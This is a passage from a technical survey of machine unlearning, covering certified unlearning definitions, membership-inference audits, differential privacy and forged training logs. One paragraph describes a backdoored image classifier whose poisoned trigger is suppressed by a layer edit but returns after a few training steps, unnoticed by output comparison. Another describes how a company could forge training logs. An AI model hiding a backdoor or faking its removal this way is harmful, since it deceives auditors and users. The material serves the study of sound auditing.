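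The definition of unlearning in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* allows any reference procedure that has no access to the forget set, including one that returns an untrained network. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) points out that the reference model may therefore be very different from a retrained one. The reference procedure has to be chosen before the dataset. Otherwise a company that didn't change its model would satisfy the definition, because the reference could be a program with the original model's parameters written into it. This is why the definition makes no sense for a single dataset and forget set. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoids the problem by combining one retain set with many forget sets. After unlearning, the models must all be close to the same reference.

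A method that meets the retraining version for every dataset and forget set also meets Koloskova's version with the same ε, since retraining is one of the permitted references. Sekhari's version also implies Koloskova's. A floor from Sarmasarkar's audit can therefore refute a claim under any of these definitions, provided the claim covers forget sets of the size audited. A floor from the competition's comparison with retraining can refute only claims about retraining, so model clipping's certificate could still be correct even if the method had a large ε in the competition.

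A certificate also applies to only one training algorithm. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that any security proof for an unlearning method must take into account how the model was trained, and warns against relying on certified unlearning for privacy without also analysing its correctness.

### Which way a mismatch errs

Most experiments cover less than a certificate does.

| | Data and forget sets | What the attacker sees | Examples judged together |
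|---|---|---|---|
| Typical certificate | Every dataset, every forget set up to a stated size | All published parameters | The whole forget set |
| Competition's ε | One dataset, one forget set | One output score | One photograph |
| Hayes and colleagues' image test | Random halves of one dataset, many forget sets | One output score | One image, with results averaged over many |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues' network audits | One retain set, random halves of one pool | Outputs on the whole pool | The whole forget set |

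Testing fewer datasets, hiding the parameters from the attacker or looking at one example at a time can only lower the ε that an attack finds. A valid lower bound from a narrow test is therefore still evidence against a broad claim of a smaller ε, but a low result leaves most of the claim untested.

An unlearning method can match retraining exactly on one dataset and fail on another. Suppose a "model" is the median of some numbers, or the lower of the two middle values when their count is even. The datasets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 6} both have a median of 5. Retraining without the 5 gives 1 for the first dataset and 4 for the second. A method that receives only the old median and the deleted value gets the same input in both cases. If it always outputs 1, a test on the first dataset gives ε = 0, but no method of this kind can satisfy the definition on both datasets unless δ is at least 0.5.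 *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses the same idea to derive limits for several standard learning algorithms.

An attack that uses only a model's outputs can miss a lot of information held in its parameters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model there is another with identical outputs on every input, whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the original model. Zero weights disconnect those features from the output. Every output-based attack therefore yields the same ε for both models, although someone reading the second model's parameters could recover whatever the original features revealed.

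The group also tested a classifier with a *backdoor*, a trigger planted through poisoned training images. Knowing only 10% of those images, they edited one layer and reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. The trigger worked again after one to ten further training steps. Retraining without the known images left the success rate at 76% to 100%, because the other poisoned images were still in the data. Comparing the two models' outputs would therefore have flagged the edited model for resisting the trigger more than the retrained one, without revealing that it still contained the backdoor.

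The estimate can be too high for the claim under test when the attacker sees something that the certificate does not cover. Neel and colleagues let some of their algorithms keep a secret internal state and add noise only to the published model. An auditor with access to the secret state might recognise deleted data in it, but that would not refute a guarantee about the published model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give their attacker the initial weights and the order of the training data, so they first checked that the certificates for model clipping and *Rewind-to-Delete* still hold against such an attacker. A bound computed at δ = 0 can also be too high for a certificate with a positive δ.

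### Private training as unlearning

If a company trains with differential privacy, leaving the model unchanged can count as unlearning. The protection weakens as the forget set grows. Let D₀ be the full dataset and remove k people one at a time, ending with Dₖ. Applying the privacy inequality at every step gives

$$\Pr[A(D_0)\in R]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_k)\in R]+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right),$$

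and the same holds in the other direction. For training with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this guarantees the following.

| People in the forget set | Guaranteed ε | Guaranteed δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00016 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 10 | Above 1, so no guarantee |

If δ is fixed, ε can grow faster than the group size. In the Gaussian framework of Dong and colleagues, μ for a group of k people is at most k times μ for one person. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.1 for one person corresponds to an ε of about 0.34. For ten people, μ can reach 1, which corresponds to an ε of 4.38, almost 13 times as large.

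Methods designed for unlearning can handle more deletions than differentially private learning. Sekhari and colleagues studied how many of n training examples can be deleted before a model with d parameters loses accuracy on new data. Differentially private learning in general guarantees only about $n/d^{1/2}$ deletions, while their unlearning algorithm for convex losses allows about $n/d^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a million examples and 10,000 parameters would give 10,000 deletions with private learning and 100,000 with their algorithm. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the private approach, so a better proof cannot raise that approach's guarantee much.

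Good unlearning does not imply private training. Guo and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier can support perfect unlearning but is not differentially private. A membership inference attack on the original model therefore gives a lower bound on the ε of its training, but not on the ε of unlearning, unless the unlearning method leaves the model unchanged.

The competition's test would give misleading results for privately trained models, because every run started from the same original model. If a company correctly left such a model unchanged, it would submit 512 identical copies and could receive an infinite ε, even though its method satisfies the definition.

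The formula for groups also cannot combine the competition's separate values of ε into one for the whole forget set. The formula starts from the effect of removing one person from the data, whereas the competition removed the whole forget set and then looked at one photograph at a time. For example, suppose retrained models classify each of two photographs correctly half of the time, independently. Unlearned models also classify each one correctly half of the time, but always get both right or both wrong. Either photograph alone gives ε = 0. But half of the retrained models get exactly one right and no unlearned model does, so no finite ε holds for the pair at any δ below 0.5.

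### When there was nothing to forget

A low ε can also mean that the forgotten example never had a detectable effect on the original model. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, tested this with deletions they knew were complete. They trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one target example at a time, and used a membership inference attack to tell whether a model had trained on the target. The attack failed to detect many deletions within the permitted false positive rate, although its average AUC was above chance.

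For 7.8% of the targets, the attack detected the deletion only when it used more of the model's internal representation than the 36 dimensions that the final layer uses. Other targets went undetected in every representation the group tried. A failed attack can therefore mean either that the example left no trace or that the trace was somewhere the attack didn't examine.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on attacks that use one shared representation to check many targets. Suppose each of n targets has its own linear score, which responds strongly when that target is deleted and at most ρ times as strongly when another one is. The representation then needs at least

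$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}$$

dimensions. For 1,000 targets and ρ = 0.1, that is 91. Partial deletions cause further trouble. If the request is to delete examples 1 and 2, a score that reacts to the loss of example 1 alone will look reliable as long as the auditor compares the result only with deletions of unrelated examples. The auditor should also test models that lost example 1 but kept example 2.

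Kleiman and colleagues use measures such as the *memorisation score* to find the low-influence examples that a company could skip. This score is the chance that a model classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. Computing it exactly would require retraining many models, so they estimate influence from slopes and curvatures of the loss or from the model's outputs. Leaving low-influence examples out of the forget and retain sets cut the running time of unlearning by up to about half, with little change in membership inference accuracy.

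Those results do not guarantee a small ε for the skipped examples. Suppose a model classifies a photograph correctly 99.9% of the time after training on it and 98% of the time otherwise. The memorisation score is only 0.019, but errors are 20 times as common without the photograph, so ε is at least log 20 ≈ 3.0. A group of examples can also affect the model even if no single example does. For instance, removing one of ten copies of a picture may change nothing, while removing all ten changes the model's answer.

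A baseline would make low estimates easier to interpret. Before testing an unlearning method, the auditor can run the same attacks on original and retrained models and compute the ε for no unlearning. The table uses invented numbers to show how to read the two values together, assuming there are enough models to measure both well.

| ε, original against retrained | ε, unlearned against retrained | Likely explanation |
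|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The attack found no influence to remove, so the test is uninformative |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | The method removed most of the influence that the attack could detect |
| 4.0 | 3.9 | The method left the influence in place or replaced it with another detectable change |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | The method introduced a detectable change of its own |

This baseline adds little computation when an evaluation already trains a separate original model for each unlearning run, as Triantafillou and colleagues did after the competition. An auditor could also use it to choose examples worth testing, as RULI does with its vulnerable images, as long as the final estimate comes from different models. A large drop from the baseline is not a guarantee, because the best attack on an unlearned model may differ from the best attack on the original.

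### What one model cannot show

All of these estimates come from running an algorithm many times, but a person who asks a company to delete a photograph wants to know whether one particular model has unlearned it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can tell this from the model alone, because training with and without the photograph can lead to the same parameters.

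Each step in training a neural network averages the slopes of the loss over a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. Different batches can have almost the same average, especially large ones, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the batch size. Thudi and colleagues use the term *forging* for a deception that relies on this similarity. A dishonest company could take its training log and replace every batch that contains the deleted photograph with a batch that lacks it but produces nearly the same step. The new log would appear to show that the company had trained the existing model without the photograph.

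They tried it on a small network for handwritten digits. For a step that used the deleted example, they drew many random batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the logged ones. They conclude that definitions based on the final parameters are wrong, since a company could "unlearn" without changing its model.

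Later work questions how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that the errors in existing forged logs are often orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences from honestly repeating a training step, so a careful verifier could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn example almost never works as a forgery. An attacker might still engineer one.

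Even perfect forging would not undermine the (ε, δ) definition, which compares how often two procedures produce each kind of model. Suppose 40% of original models and 10% of retrained ones give the deleted photograph a probability above 0.9. A single model in that range could have come from either procedure. But a company that always returned the original model would be four times as likely as retraining to produce such a model, so its ε would be at least log 4 ≈ 1.39. An auditor could detect this by running both procedures many times. Thudi and colleagues also describe how a forger could match the whole distribution of training logs, but that forger works from logs of training on the deleted data, and a reference procedure never uses that data.

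Testing the algorithm does not show whether the company used it. Thudi's team points out that the guarantees of certified methods do not apply if the company runs something else. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, study a company that makes only a fraction of the required change to its model's parameters. They prove that, for convex models, an auditor who can only query the released model cannot detect this without also learning something about the membership of people whose data stayed. The model's answers that show the change was incomplete also reveal retained examples that affect the model in nearly the same way as the forgotten ones.

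Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof could show that a company ran a stated program on stated data. Thudi and colleagues caution that this would not be enough, because the company could run the program correctly on a forged batch. The auditor would also need a record of where the training data came from.
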